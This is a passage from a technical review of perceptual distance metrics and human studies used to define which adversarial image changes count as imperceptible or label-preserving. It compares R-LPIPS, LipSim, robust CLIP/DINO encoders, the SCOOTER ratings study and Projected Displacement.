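Ghazanfari and colleagues also replaced LPIPS with R-LPIPS in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of the admissible set. On CIFAR-10, a network with perceptual adversarial training classified 9.8% of pictures correctly under the LPA attack with an LPIPS bound of 0.5, and 0.2% with an R-LPIPS bound of 0.5. They conclude that R-LPIPS yields stronger attacks, but it gives many altered pictures a much smaller distance than LPIPS does, so the same bound probably allows larger changes. They describe the changes in their printed examples as invisible but did not test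 this on participants.

LipSim replaces training against attacks with a proof. Its network f is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output never moves further than its input:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖, with both lengths measured in L2.

Each layer has this property by construction, so the whole network has it too. A last step scales the output to length 1, and the distance between pictures x and z is d(x, z) = 1 − ⟨f(x), f(z)⟩, where the brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. The guarantee follows in one line:

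|d(x + δ, z) − d(x, z)| = |⟨f(x + δ) − f(x), f(z)⟩| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ · ‖f(z)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

The same reasoning gives a certified radius for a 2AFC choice between x₀ and x₁. The radius is the gap between their distances from the reference, divided by ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖. If the gap is 0.1 and the two outputs lie 0.5 apart, no change to the reference with an L2 norm below 0.2 can reverse the ranking.

The network first learned to imitate DreamSim on ImageNet and then trained on NIGHTS. One version agreed with people on 82.9% of the NIGHTS test cases, well below DreamSim's 96.2%. Its certified accuracy was 66.4% at a radius of 36/255, 44.9% at 72/255 and 23.5% at 108/255. Another version agreed with people on 85.6% of cases with unaltered pictures, but its certified accuracy at the largest radius was only 11.2%.

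These radii are small: an L2 norm of 108/255 allows a one-step change to only 11,664 of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 photograph. For a picture and its altered copy, LipSim's two properties limit the distance to ½‖δ‖². That limit reaches 2, the largest value the distance can take, when ‖δ‖ is 2. Slightly brightening the photograph made a change with an L2 norm of 12.2, so the proof doesn't limit the distance below its maximum in that case. The proof also doesn't rule out the second error, because a network that gave every picture the same output would satisfy the guarantee and still score a cat and a lorry as identical.

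Croce and colleagues started from large vision models and made the whole encoder robust, rather than a set of weights on top of it. Their encoders, CLIP and DINO, turn a picture into a list of numbers, and the distance depends on the angle between two such lists. One of their training methods, FARE, needs no labels. It adjusts the new encoder φ to keep

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

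small, where φ_orig is the original encoder. Even the worst altered version of a picture should then get nearly the output that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. The other method, TeCoA, uses ImageNet labels and is available only for CLIP, which can also encode text.

The table gives their results for several distances. Neither robust encoder had trained on human similarity judgements.

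| Distance | NIGHTS, unaltered | NIGHTS, L∞ = 4/255 | NIGHTS, L2 = 3 | BAPPS, unaltered | BAPPS, L∞ = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| Robust DINO (FARE) | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |
| CLIP (ConvNeXt) | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
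| Robust CLIP (TeCoA, ConvNeXt) | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% | 74.1% | 26.8% |

The low BAPPS figures should be read with some allowance, because many of the patches being compared are about equally far from the reference, and people often disagreed about which was closer. BAPPS is still the more relevant test for adversarial images because it concerns damage to fine detail.

### Do the repairs escape the regress?

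All three repairs use a pixel norm, the kind of measure learned distances were meant to replace, to define which changes should leave the distance almost unaffected. R-LPIPS trains within L∞ or L2 bounds, LipSim certifies an L2 ball, and the robust encoders train within an L∞ bound of 4/255. Croce and colleagues treat their L2 attack as a stand-in for unfamiliar threats, but it is also bounded by a pixel norm.

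A badly chosen bound could reproduce both errors. Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted changes of 4/255 more often than not, so training an encoder within that bound pushes it to assign small distances to some visible changes. The bound also excludes faint bending and one-pixel shifts of sharp edges, so robustness within it does not show that the distance stays small for those changes.

The circularity is less serious than it looks, because training on a pixel bound doesn't require the bound to describe the whole admissible set. If the bound is small enough, the images within it certainly belong to the set. The network then has to generalise from those examples, and experiments on people can show whether it does so the way people do.

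The results on unaltered pictures suggest that some of this generalisation occurs. Robust training raised every CLIP encoder's agreement with people, on both datasets and with both methods, generally by 3 to 7 percentage points. DINO gained 0.7 points on NIGHTS and 2.9 on BAPPS. A mere return to pixel norms would not predict these gains, which are also surprising because robust classifiers usually lose accuracy on unaltered pictures.

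Training on human answers can provide some of the same benefit. After further training on NIGHTS, the ordinary ConvNeXt version of CLIP scored 95.4% on that dataset, and the robust versions scored 95.0% and 95.3%. The robust versions still led by more than three points on BAPPS, which was not used in that training.

Croce and colleagues suggest that robust training suppresses features that mean nothing to people and makes a network rely more on shape than on texture. The metamer experiments support the first idea better than the second. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not, and neither did training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape.

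Metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than photographs, and greater robustness did not reliably make them easier to recognise. Across 25 such networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust, and people recognised the metamers of one much better than those of the other. Adversarial training penalises a network for responding to changes that people miss, but not directly for ignoring changes that people see. A distance can therefore be robust to attack and still place very different pictures close together.

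An experiment by Croce and colleagues suggests that their own encoders make this second error. Starting from a grey image, they adjusted the pixels until the encoder's output pointed in nearly the same direction as its output for a chosen photograph. The result was noise with ordinary CLIP and a recognisable version of the photograph's content with robust CLIP. Robust CLIP is clearly better, but a recognisable reconstruction can still differ visibly from the photograph. A threshold on the robust distance could therefore accept such an image even when altered pictures must look identical to the originals.

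## How well do the metrics agree with people who are shown the images?

The human judgements behind LPIPS, DreamSim and their robust successors mostly concern ordinary damage such as blur, or related pictures made by an image generator. Adversarial images differ from these because a program has chosen each change for its effect on a classifier. Two experiments collected people's ratings of adversarial images and compared them with many metrics. Nearly every metric ranked the images much as people did when they could see the original next to the altered image, but hardly any did when people saw the altered image alone.

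### With the original alongside

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, attacked twelve ImageNet photographs with six methods at five strengths each, producing 360 altered images. The damage ranged from invisible to severe, and for the fast gradient sign method the largest ε was 200 times the smallest. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, eighteen people viewed each altered image beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

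The researchers then computed 15 image-quality metrics and three Lp norms for every pair. A rank correlation of 1 means a metric puts the images in the same order as people, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Metric | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion), the best of the 15 | 0.973 |
| L2 | 0.958 |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
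| L0 | 0.915 |
| UQI (a forerunner of SSIM), the worst of the 15 | 0.907 |
| L∞ | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable for adversarial images and that quality metrics should replace them. Their results support this for L∞ but not for L2, which only MAD beat. L2 scored lower than PSNR on a different measure, the ordinary correlation after fitting a curve (0.914 against 0.962). But for images of the same size, PSNR is L2 on a logarithmic scale, so that gap comes from the fitted curve and not from any difference in the information the two metrics contain about the images.

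### Without the original

In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues showed people images without the originals, because their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example depends on whether an image looks modified on its own. Three of the six attacks they tested change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, while cAdv and Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolour it region by region. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step.

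All six attacked a ResNet-50 network adversarially trained against L∞ changes of 4/255, so faint pixel noise would rarely fool it. The originals were 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the network labelled correctly with high confidence. The researchers had checked them by hand and removed or cropped pictures with watermarks, filters or coloured borders, which people might have mistaken for adversarial changes.

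The study had 346 participants, with 50 to 74 for each attack. Each participant had to pass a colour vision test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. They then rated 50 unaltered and 50 altered images, one at a time and in random order, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The study used six more images to check whether they were paying attention.

The instructions listed signs to look for, including odd colours and unusually sharp edges, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. A moderator who checks uploads all day would probably be less suspicious, so participants could notice an attack that many real viewers would miss.

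### How to show that nobody notices

In most experiments, the researcher assumes that two groups of images look equally genuine, and drops the assumption only if the ratings differ by more than chance would explain. This test can't support a claim that an attack is invisible, because a study that is too small can miss a real difference, and with only a handful of participants almost any attack would pass.

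Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the two mean ratings differ by at least a chosen margin. Fazlija and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 points. To call an attack imperceptible, a researcher must reject two hypotheses at the 5% level: that the altered images score on average at least 0.2 lower than the originals, and that they score at least 0.2 higher.

Suppose altered images score 0.1 points lower on average, with a standard error of 0.03. An ordinary test detects a difference because 0.1 is more than three standard errors from zero. The attack also passes the equivalence test because 0.1 is more than three standard errors below the 0.2 margin. In a smaller study with a standard error of 0.1, the ordinary test would detect no difference, and the attack would fail the equivalence test for lack of evidence.

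The researchers set the margin of 0.2 by simulation. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and measured how much the mean rating of unaltered photographs varied between groups. For SemanticAdv, the mean ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, so the margin allows an attack about as much deviation as chance produces between groups of raters. The margin is a convention rather than a threshold of human vision, because larger groups would vary less and suggest a tighter margin even though the images would look the same.

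### All six attacks failed

| Attack | Fooled the network | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, unaltered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

These gaps prove that people notice the changes, because even the smallest is more than five times the margin. Failing an equivalence test would not prove this by itself. A seventh experiment tested an attack that never had access to the target network and tried to keep its changes as small as possible. Only 108 of its images fooled the network, and these also failed the equivalence test, with a mean of −0.52 compared with 0.49 for the unaltered photographs.

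The result applies to attacks on a robust network. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that the images from NCF and cAdv looked more altered than the samples in the papers that introduced those attacks. They suggest that the samples selected for the earlier papers may have been flattering, or that a robust network takes larger changes to fool. If the second explanation is right, the same attacks might produce less visibly altered images against an ordinary network.

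They also conclude that success against the network does not correlate with how genuine the images look, but the table suggests a trade-off. AdvPP fooled the network least often and looked the most genuine, SemanticAdv came next on both counts, and NCF fooled the network most often and looked the least genuine. The rank correlation between success and mean rating is −0.83, though six attacks are too few to confirm a trade-off.

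The ratings of unaltered photographs also depended on the images mixed in with them. The photographs averaged 1.03 when shown with NCF's garish images and 0.59 when shown with AdvPP's subtler ones. People also took several minutes longer over the task with AdvPP. The difference in ratings is more than twice the margin, although the photographs came from the same collection. Mean ratings from different experiments are therefore hard to compare, and each attack needs its own unaltered controls.

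### Fifteen metrics, one image at a time

Fazlija and colleagues averaged the ratings for each altered image and compared the averages with 15 full-reference metrics, including SSIM, LPIPS and MAD. They calculated a separate rank correlation for each attack. A positive correlation means that images tend to look more genuine to people when the metric scores them as closer to their originals. The second column gives the average number of ratings per image, calculated from the numbers of participants and images.

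| Attack | Ratings per image | Best metric | TOPIQ | Worst metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 8.8 | TOPIQ, 0.459 | 0.459 | SSIM, 0.071 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | PieAPP, 0.169 | −0.057 | VIF, −0.087 |
| NCF | 1.7 | PSNR, 0.149 | 0.127 | WaDIQaM, 0.029 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | TOPIQ, 0.267 | 0.267 | CW-SSIM, 0.005 |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | TOPIQ, 0.097 | 0.097 | CW-SSIM, −0.156 |
| ACA | 2.3 | TOPIQ, 0.135 | 0.135 | CW-SSIM, 0.039 |

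TOPIQ, a neural-network quality score from 2024, agreed with people most consistently, but its agreement exceeded 0.3 for only one attack. LPIPS did not come first for any attack. CW-SSIM, the wavelet version of SSIM that tolerates small movements, came last for all three diffusion attacks.

Some of these correlations are low because the ratings are noisy. Suppose only a fifth of the variation in single ratings reflects the images, and the rest comes from differences between people and from chance. A perfect metric would then reach a correlation of about 0.55 with NCF's averages, which rest on fewer than two ratings per image, and about 0.85 with AdvPP's, which rest on about ten. Noise can't explain why the best of the 15 metrics reached only 0.097 on AdvPP, which is statistically hard to tell from zero with 241 images.

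Automated scores for whole collections of images did no better. One of these, the Fréchet distance, compares the overall spread of network features in the altered images with the spread in the originals, without pairing each altered image with its original. When the researchers combined eight automated measures into one ranking, NCF came first, although people found its images the most obviously fake. The Fréchet comparison is also flawed because the distance tends to be larger for small collections. AdvPP and SemanticAdv had the fewest successful images and the largest distances, so their distances may be large because few of their images fooled the network.

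### Why the two studies disagree

Averaging doesn't seem to explain the difference. The correlation of 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues reported for LPIPS was between group averages, but Fezza and colleagues scored images one by one and still found correlations above 0.9. In SCOOTER, even ranking the six attacks by their average TOPIQ score gives a correlation of only about 0.37 with the ranking by people's mean ratings.

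The range of perturbation strengths matters more. Almost any metric can distinguish a faint perturbation from one 200 times as strong, so pooling all the strengths raises its measured agreement with people. SCOOTER ran each attack at one setting and tested how well the metrics ranked that attack's images against each other. If a metric has a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings over a wide range of images, testing it only on images whose scores vary a fifth as much lowers the correlation to about 0.52, even though its errors are no larger. An attacker choosing between similar candidates faces this narrower, harder task.

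Participants in the studies also answered different questions. When they had both an image and its original on the screen, they judged how far apart the two were, which is what a full-reference metric measures. In SCOOTER, they judged whether an image looked tampered with, which depends on what it shows. Turning a white wall pale green changes the image a lot but looks fine, whereas a small purple patch on a face changes it less and looks fake. ACA's images are an extreme case, since they are new pictures that only vaguely resemble their originals. Even a perfect measure of distance from the original would therefore not fully predict which images people think have been tampered with.

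High correlations in side-by-side experiments therefore support using a metric to estimate, at least roughly and across a wide range of alteration strengths, whether an image looks identical to its original. They give little evidence that the metric can estimate whether an image looks genuine.

### A language model as the judge

Human ratings are slow and cost money, so Fazlija and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images and text. They adapted the participants' instructions for the model, which rated each picture from −2 to +2 without seeing the original. It gave 96% of the unaltered photographs a positive rating.

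| Attack | Mean rating by people | Mean rating by GPT-4o | Share GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% |

GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from four of the six attacks. It did worst on AdvPP, which people also found hardest to spot, and on average rated its images as real. GPT-4o can therefore screen out plainly visible attacks before a human study, but any attack it misses still needs to be tested on people. Newer models may do better. An attacker could also optimise images against the model used as the judge, as others have done with LPIPS.

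### A person inside the search

People usually see adversarial images only after the search for them has ended. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* put a person inside the search, using an evolutionary method called CMA-ES:

1. The program draws a set of altered images at random from a probability distribution.
2. It blacks out any image that the classifier still labels correctly.
3. A person picks the remaining images that look most like the original.
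4. The program shifts the distribution towards the chosen images, and the cycle repeats.

The method suits people because it only requires them to pick the best candidates, not to supply gradients or numerical distances. People are better at choosing between pictures than at scoring them numerically.

How much work the person has to do depends on how many ways an image can change. When the program could only darken the red, green and blue channels, which takes three numbers, three rounds of picking five images from up to 20 were enough. When it could change each of the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture, the person had to pick two of four images 180 times. Each pick has six possible outcomes, so the 180 picks supply at most about 465 bits of information, or less than half a bit per pixel. That little information can steer the search towards better-looking images, but it can't determine the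 boundary of the admissible set in 1,024 dimensions.

The researchers thought the results looked better than images from the same search guided by the L1 norm, particularly for changes of colour, but they reported no independent ratings. They also attacked MNIST networks trained to withstand L∞ changes of 0.02 to 0.2. The fast gradient sign method, limited to the same bounds, fooled these networks on 0% to 37% of images, while the search with a person fooled them on 47% to 83%. That comparison favours the search, because it had no L∞ limit and accepted any image that people could still read correctly. It shows that the networks fail outside the bound, but they were trained to withstand only changes within it.

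A more fundamental limitation is that the person only ranks candidates. The search returns the misclassified image that looks closest to the original among those it has found, but that image may still look obviously different. Someone would have to judge separately whether it is admissible.

### Can people define a set that a program must search?

A SCOOTER experiment costs about £215 per attack, including payments to people who failed the checks. Its 50 participants give 5,000 ratings, so each rating costs about 4.3p. That is cheap for a final test, but adversarial training would need far more ratings. A single pass over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with ten attack steps for each, produces 500,000 altered images. Rating each one once would cost about £21,500 and, at the average of 6.8 seconds per rating, take more than 900 hours. The full total would be higher, because training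 usually involves many passes and one person's rating of each image would not be reliable.

Even with enough money to pay people to judge every image, their judgments could not replace a metric in projected gradient descent. When an image falls outside the admissible set, the algorithm must find the nearest image inside it. A person who sees that a picture looks fake can't say which of its 3,072 values should change, or by how much.

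SCOOTER's test also compares averages, so its result applies to an attack as a whole, not to individual images. Suppose that 5% of an attack's images are plainly fake and everyone rates them −2, while the rest score 0.9, like the originals. The mean falls by only 0.145, so with enough participants the attack would still pass as imperceptible. To find out whether a particular image is admissible, a researcher would have to collect many ratings of that image.

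Fazlija and colleagues suggest using their 34,600 ratings to develop a better metric. A program could then compute the metric as often as needed. But an attack that searches for images with good scores would also find images that the metric wrongly scores as good, so people would still have to check a sample of the results.

### What recent papers claim

In their review of unrestricted attacks, Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers either did not assess how the images looked or relied entirely on automated scores. The SemanticAdv paper is in the first group, and the DiffAttack and ACA papers are in the second. Other papers asked people to judge the images but typically left out safeguards such as attention checks or a calculation of how many participants they needed.

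Some recent papers report the scores and make a more modest claim. *RAID*, which contains 216,000 altered pictures, gives average scores at each of its three L∞ bounds:

| L∞ bound | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The paper treats these numbers as evidence of how much the measured distortion grows, not of whether anyone can see it. It describes the changes at the two higher bounds as clearly measurable.

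In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied attacks with a limit on the L1 norm, the total size of all the changes. These attacks tend to change a few values a great deal. When the researchers also capped the change to any single value at 4/255, one attack on ImageNet photographs still fooled the network 85% of the time, compared with 89% without the cap. The median LPIPS distance fell by 68% and the median DISTS distance by 62%. They too claim only that the measured distortion is lower, not that people can't see the changes. This caution is sensible, because the cap spreads the changes over many more values, and whether people notice a few large changes or many small ones more easily depends on the picture.

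An attacked image's score is easier to interpret next to the score for a harmless edit. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* uses a two-pixel crop as the harmless edit, but this comparison reflects SSIM's sensitivity to movement more than the visibility of the attack. Compression or mild noise would be fairer because neither shifts the image.

Other systems need a fixed cut-off because they must decide about every picture. Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, designed a way for a server to check uploads against a list of flagged pictures by comparing short codes rather than the pictures. Two pictures match if the total upward change and the total downward change in their pixel values are both below a limit. Asghar and colleagues argue that a suitable limit forces an attacker to spoil the picture to escape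 detection. That holds for added noise, but shifting a picture slightly can exceed the limit and leave it looking as good as before. A higher limit would catch more of these shifts, but the computing time grows with the square of the limit, so both computing time and human vision restrict the choice of cut-off.

When a change doesn't need to be invisible, researchers can ask people which version of an image they prefer. *VEILLENS* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) describes a tool that edits a photograph before its owner posts it, removing details that an AI model could use to work out where it was taken or how the people in it are related. The edits can be obvious to anyone who has the original, so the researchers asked 25 people which version they preferred, and 106 of the 150 answers favoured the edited one.

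## Can the set be defined by which changes alter the correct label?

A definition based on labels doesn't require measuring how visible a change is. It includes every altered image that keeps the original's correct label, however different it looks, and excludes every image whose correct label has changed, however small the change. Borji uses this kind of condition, requiring that o(x′) = o(x), where o is the label that people consider correct.

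One advantage of such a definition is that a classifier that always gives the correct label has no adversarial examples, as *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* points out. An Lp bound doesn't guarantee this. If the bound allows an altered "3" that everyone now reads as a "5", a classifier that answers "5" counts as fooled.

### The opposite mistake

An ordinary attack exploits a classifier that responds to changes that don't matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied classifiers that ignore changes that do matter. They call x′ an invariance-based adversarial example of x if

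F(x′) = F(x) and o(x′) ≠ o(x).

To find such images, they built a network that can also run backwards and reconstruct a picture from its internal values. Only some of those values affect the label. The researchers combined the values that affect the label from one ImageNet photograph with the rest of the values from a second photograph, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A gradient-based search produced similar pictures for ResNet-152, an ordinary network that cannot run backwards.

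Jacobsen and colleagues set no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, added the limit ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Without it the attack is trivial, because anyone could take an unaltered "8" that the classifier misreads as a "3" and call it an altered version of some real "3". Their definition also requires the new label to be recognisable, so meaningless noise does not count. The digits that Sharif and colleagues redrew by hand, which people read as other digits, fit this definition whenever the classifier kept its old answer.

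### A hundred digits and forty people

Tramèr and colleagues made these images automatically from 100 MNIST test digits. For each test digit, their program slightly rotated, shifted and resized training digits of other classes and looked for a close match. For the L0 version, it copied over only the clusters of pixels that seemed necessary to change the digit. For the L∞ version, it moved every pixel towards the matching digit as far as the bound allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an editor that enforced the bound.

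Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label.

| Bound | Label changed, automatic | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (26 pixels on average when successful) | 55% | not reported |
| L∞ = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network had a certificate, a proof that for 87% of test digits no L∞ change of up to 0.4 could make it depart from the correct test label. On the 100 automatically generated images at that bound, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human raters only 63% of the time. On the 50 images made by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees only that the network's label stays the same, and for many of these images the correct label had changed.

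The next table covers only the automatic images whose label changed. It shows how often six other networks gave the new label.

| Bound | Undefended network | Five defended networks |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 80% | 27–58% |
| L∞ = 0.3 | 33% | 0–19% |
| L∞ = 0.4 | 51% | 8–27% |

Every defended network did worse than the undefended one. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports the same pattern. But the samples are small. The row for 0.3 covers 21 images, so 33% against 19% means seven correct answers against four. Some defences were also tested on changes that were larger than those they were built to resist, or of a different kind. The undefended network was already wrong on two-thirds of the 0.3 images, so defensive training made an existing fault worse.

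A second experiment supports the link to training more directly. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against L∞ changes of increasing size, up to 0.4. Networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less often about the altered digits.

### Why too large a bound causes the error

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different recognisable label. If the training bound ε is larger than ε*(x), adversarial training penalises the network for giving some altered images their new correct label. If ε is smaller, this doesn't happen, but the network may still fail on changes larger than ε that leave the correct label the same.

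One of the paper's examples shows why no single ε avoids both errors. Replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 norm of 19, while random noise of the same norm is imperceptible. An L2 bound therefore admits both changes or neither.

A network can learn the wrong rule and still score well on test images, as in this simplified version of the paper's toy problem. Each input consists of two numbers. The first is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the correct label. The second is +1 or −1, and in the collected data it nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second number is accurate on this data, and no L∞ change smaller than 1 alters its answer. But a change of slightly more than 0.5 is enough to flip the sign of the first number, which reverses the correct label while the classifier's answer stays the same.

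MNIST contains shortcuts of this sort because nearly all its pixels are black (0) or white (1). The number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an "8", though it is little help in recognizing "8"s in general. Changing a black or white pixel by 0.4 cannot push it past 0.5, so the clue still works after the attack.

Choosing a cautious ε does not fully solve the problem, because the unwanted invariance extends beyond the training bound. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on the digits altered at bounds of 0.3 and above. Useful robustness did not extend in this way, since a network trained at 0.3 was 92% accurate under ordinary attacks at 0.3 but 7% at 0.4. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement with people, but networks trained at large bounds still did worse than the undefended network.

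These MNIST bounds are about ten times the usual bound for CIFAR-10, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that labels changed on CIFAR-10 too. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the team's best network. The team counted a picture as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, and excluding them raised the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%.

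For 39% of the invalid pictures, the network gave the same new label as most of the raters, but the benchmark counts these answers as errors. The study did not measure how often the network wrongly kept its old answer. Those cases would be among the 7,371 pictures that the benchmark scored as correct, which the raters did not look at.

### Would a perfect distance be a perfect classifier?

A better distance might seem to be the remedy, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance d aligned with the labels if

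d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂)

whenever x₁ has the same correct label as x and x₂ has a different one. With such a distance, anyone could classify images by storing one labelled example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. Ten stored digits would be enough to read every handwritten digit correctly. The reverse also holds. Given a perfect classifier, one can set the distance to 0 for two images with the same label and to 1 for any other pair. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that, in general, nobody can hope to have an aligned distance.

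The argument rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that every image has exactly one correct label, with a "garbage" class for images that show nothing recognisable. The second is that the ordering must hold for all images, even those that share only a label, so every picture of a bicycle must be closer to every other picture of a bicycle than to any picture of something else.

The true perceptual distance, d*, would not meet the second condition. A photograph of a bicycle leaning against a wall looks more like one of the same wall without the bicycle than like one of a different bicycle on a beach. Someone who knew d* could copy a label to images that look identical to a labelled one, but could not use d* to label a new photograph. The argument is therefore no obstacle to finding a formula that determines which changes people can see.

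For a photograph of a bicycle, the complete label-based set is all images of bicycles. A program that could test membership in such sets exactly, given one photograph per class, would already be a perfect classifier.

The argument rules out only an exact distance. A good approximate distance gives a good approximate classifier, and such classifiers already exist. For example, suppose there are ten classes, and for each wrong class there is a 1% chance that a new image lies closer to that class's stored example than to the right one. The nearest-example classifier is then wrong at most 9% of the time.

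Approximation is hard because an attack searches for the cases where the approximation is wrong, so a low average error rate offers little protection. The definition also becomes circular if researchers let the classifier under test supply the "correct" labels, because the classifier would then have no adversarial examples no matter how many mistakes it makes.

### Projected Displacement

A set can also be useful without being complete. Projected Displacement (PD), the method proposed in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions*, aims to keep out changes that alter the label while admitting many large changes that don't. It calls a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it from x changes the correct label. For a perturbation δ = x′ − x,

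PD(x, δ) = max over unsafe directions u of [ max(0, ⟨δ, u⟩) / g(x, u) ].

Here u has length 1, ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the image along u, and g(x, u) is how far the image can move along u before its label changes. A change is admissible if its PD is at most 1. If δ changes the label, it moves the image past the boundary in δ's own direction, so its PD is above 1 and the exact formula excludes it. The formula also excludes some harmless changes, because a perturbation can stay within the boundary but still move the image far enough along a nearby unsafe direction to have a PD above 1.

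Nobody knows all the unsafe directions, so the practical version estimates them from labelled training images. For each class other than that of x, it stores 50 varied examples. It treats the direction from x to each stored image z as unsafe and assumes that the label changes halfway there. The formula becomes

PD(x, δ) = max over stored z of [ max(0, 2⟨δ, z − x⟩ / ‖z − x‖²) ].

An example with two pixel values shows how the limit varies. The original is at (0, 0), the stored images from other classes are at (4, 0) and (0, 10), and values are unbounded for simplicity. PD is then the largest of 0, δ₁/2 and δ₂/5.

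| Change | L2 norm | PD | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to the right | 3 | 1.5 | no |
| 3 upwards | 3 | 0.6 | yes |
| 3 to the left | 3 | 0 | yes |

The image can move 2 units to the right, 5 up and any distance to the left. The limits also depend on where the image starts. For an original at (0, 6), the same upward move of 3 has a PD of 1.5 and is inadmissible, because the stored image at (0, 10) is only 4 units from the original.

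Because the limits are flat planes, the set is convex, and an attack can easily move an image back inside if it leaves the set. This is not easy with DreamSim or LPIPS. PD also needs no pretrained network or human similarity judgements.

Rearranging the practical formula shows that PD is at most 1 exactly when the altered image is at least as close to the original, in L2, as to every stored image from another class. This is nearest-example classification on raw pixels, so the method illustrates the link that Tramèr and colleagues describe. Their own search for altered digits also compares pixels, and they say it suits datasets like MNIST, where such comparisons are meaningful. Pixel comparisons are much less suitable for photographs.

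The set therefore depends heavily on which images the program has stored. It includes any change shorter than half the distance to the nearest stored image of another class, whether or not the change alters the correct label. Suppose the nearest stored image of another class differs from the goldfinch picture by a root-mean-square 0.25 per colour value, at 224 × 224 pixels. The two images are then 97 apart in L2, so PD admits every change below 48, including the pineapple, at 19.

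### How PD sorts ordinary damage

The PD paper tests the method on photographs with common kinds of damage. In one example, the researchers altered a picture of a rose hip in four ways, each with an L∞ norm of 240/255. Gaussian noise, motion blur and stronger colours did not change the correct label, but the fourth alteration turned the rose hip into an object of another class. PD distinguishes this alteration from the other three, while L∞ cannot.

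A separate comparison with DreamSim used 30 kinds of damage at five strengths, without matching their L∞ norms. The researchers set the limits at 1 for PD and 0.25 for DreamSim, roughly half the average score for replacing a photograph with one from another class. These are some of the scores for a photograph of a lionfish:

| Change | L∞ | PD | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by another class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
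| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
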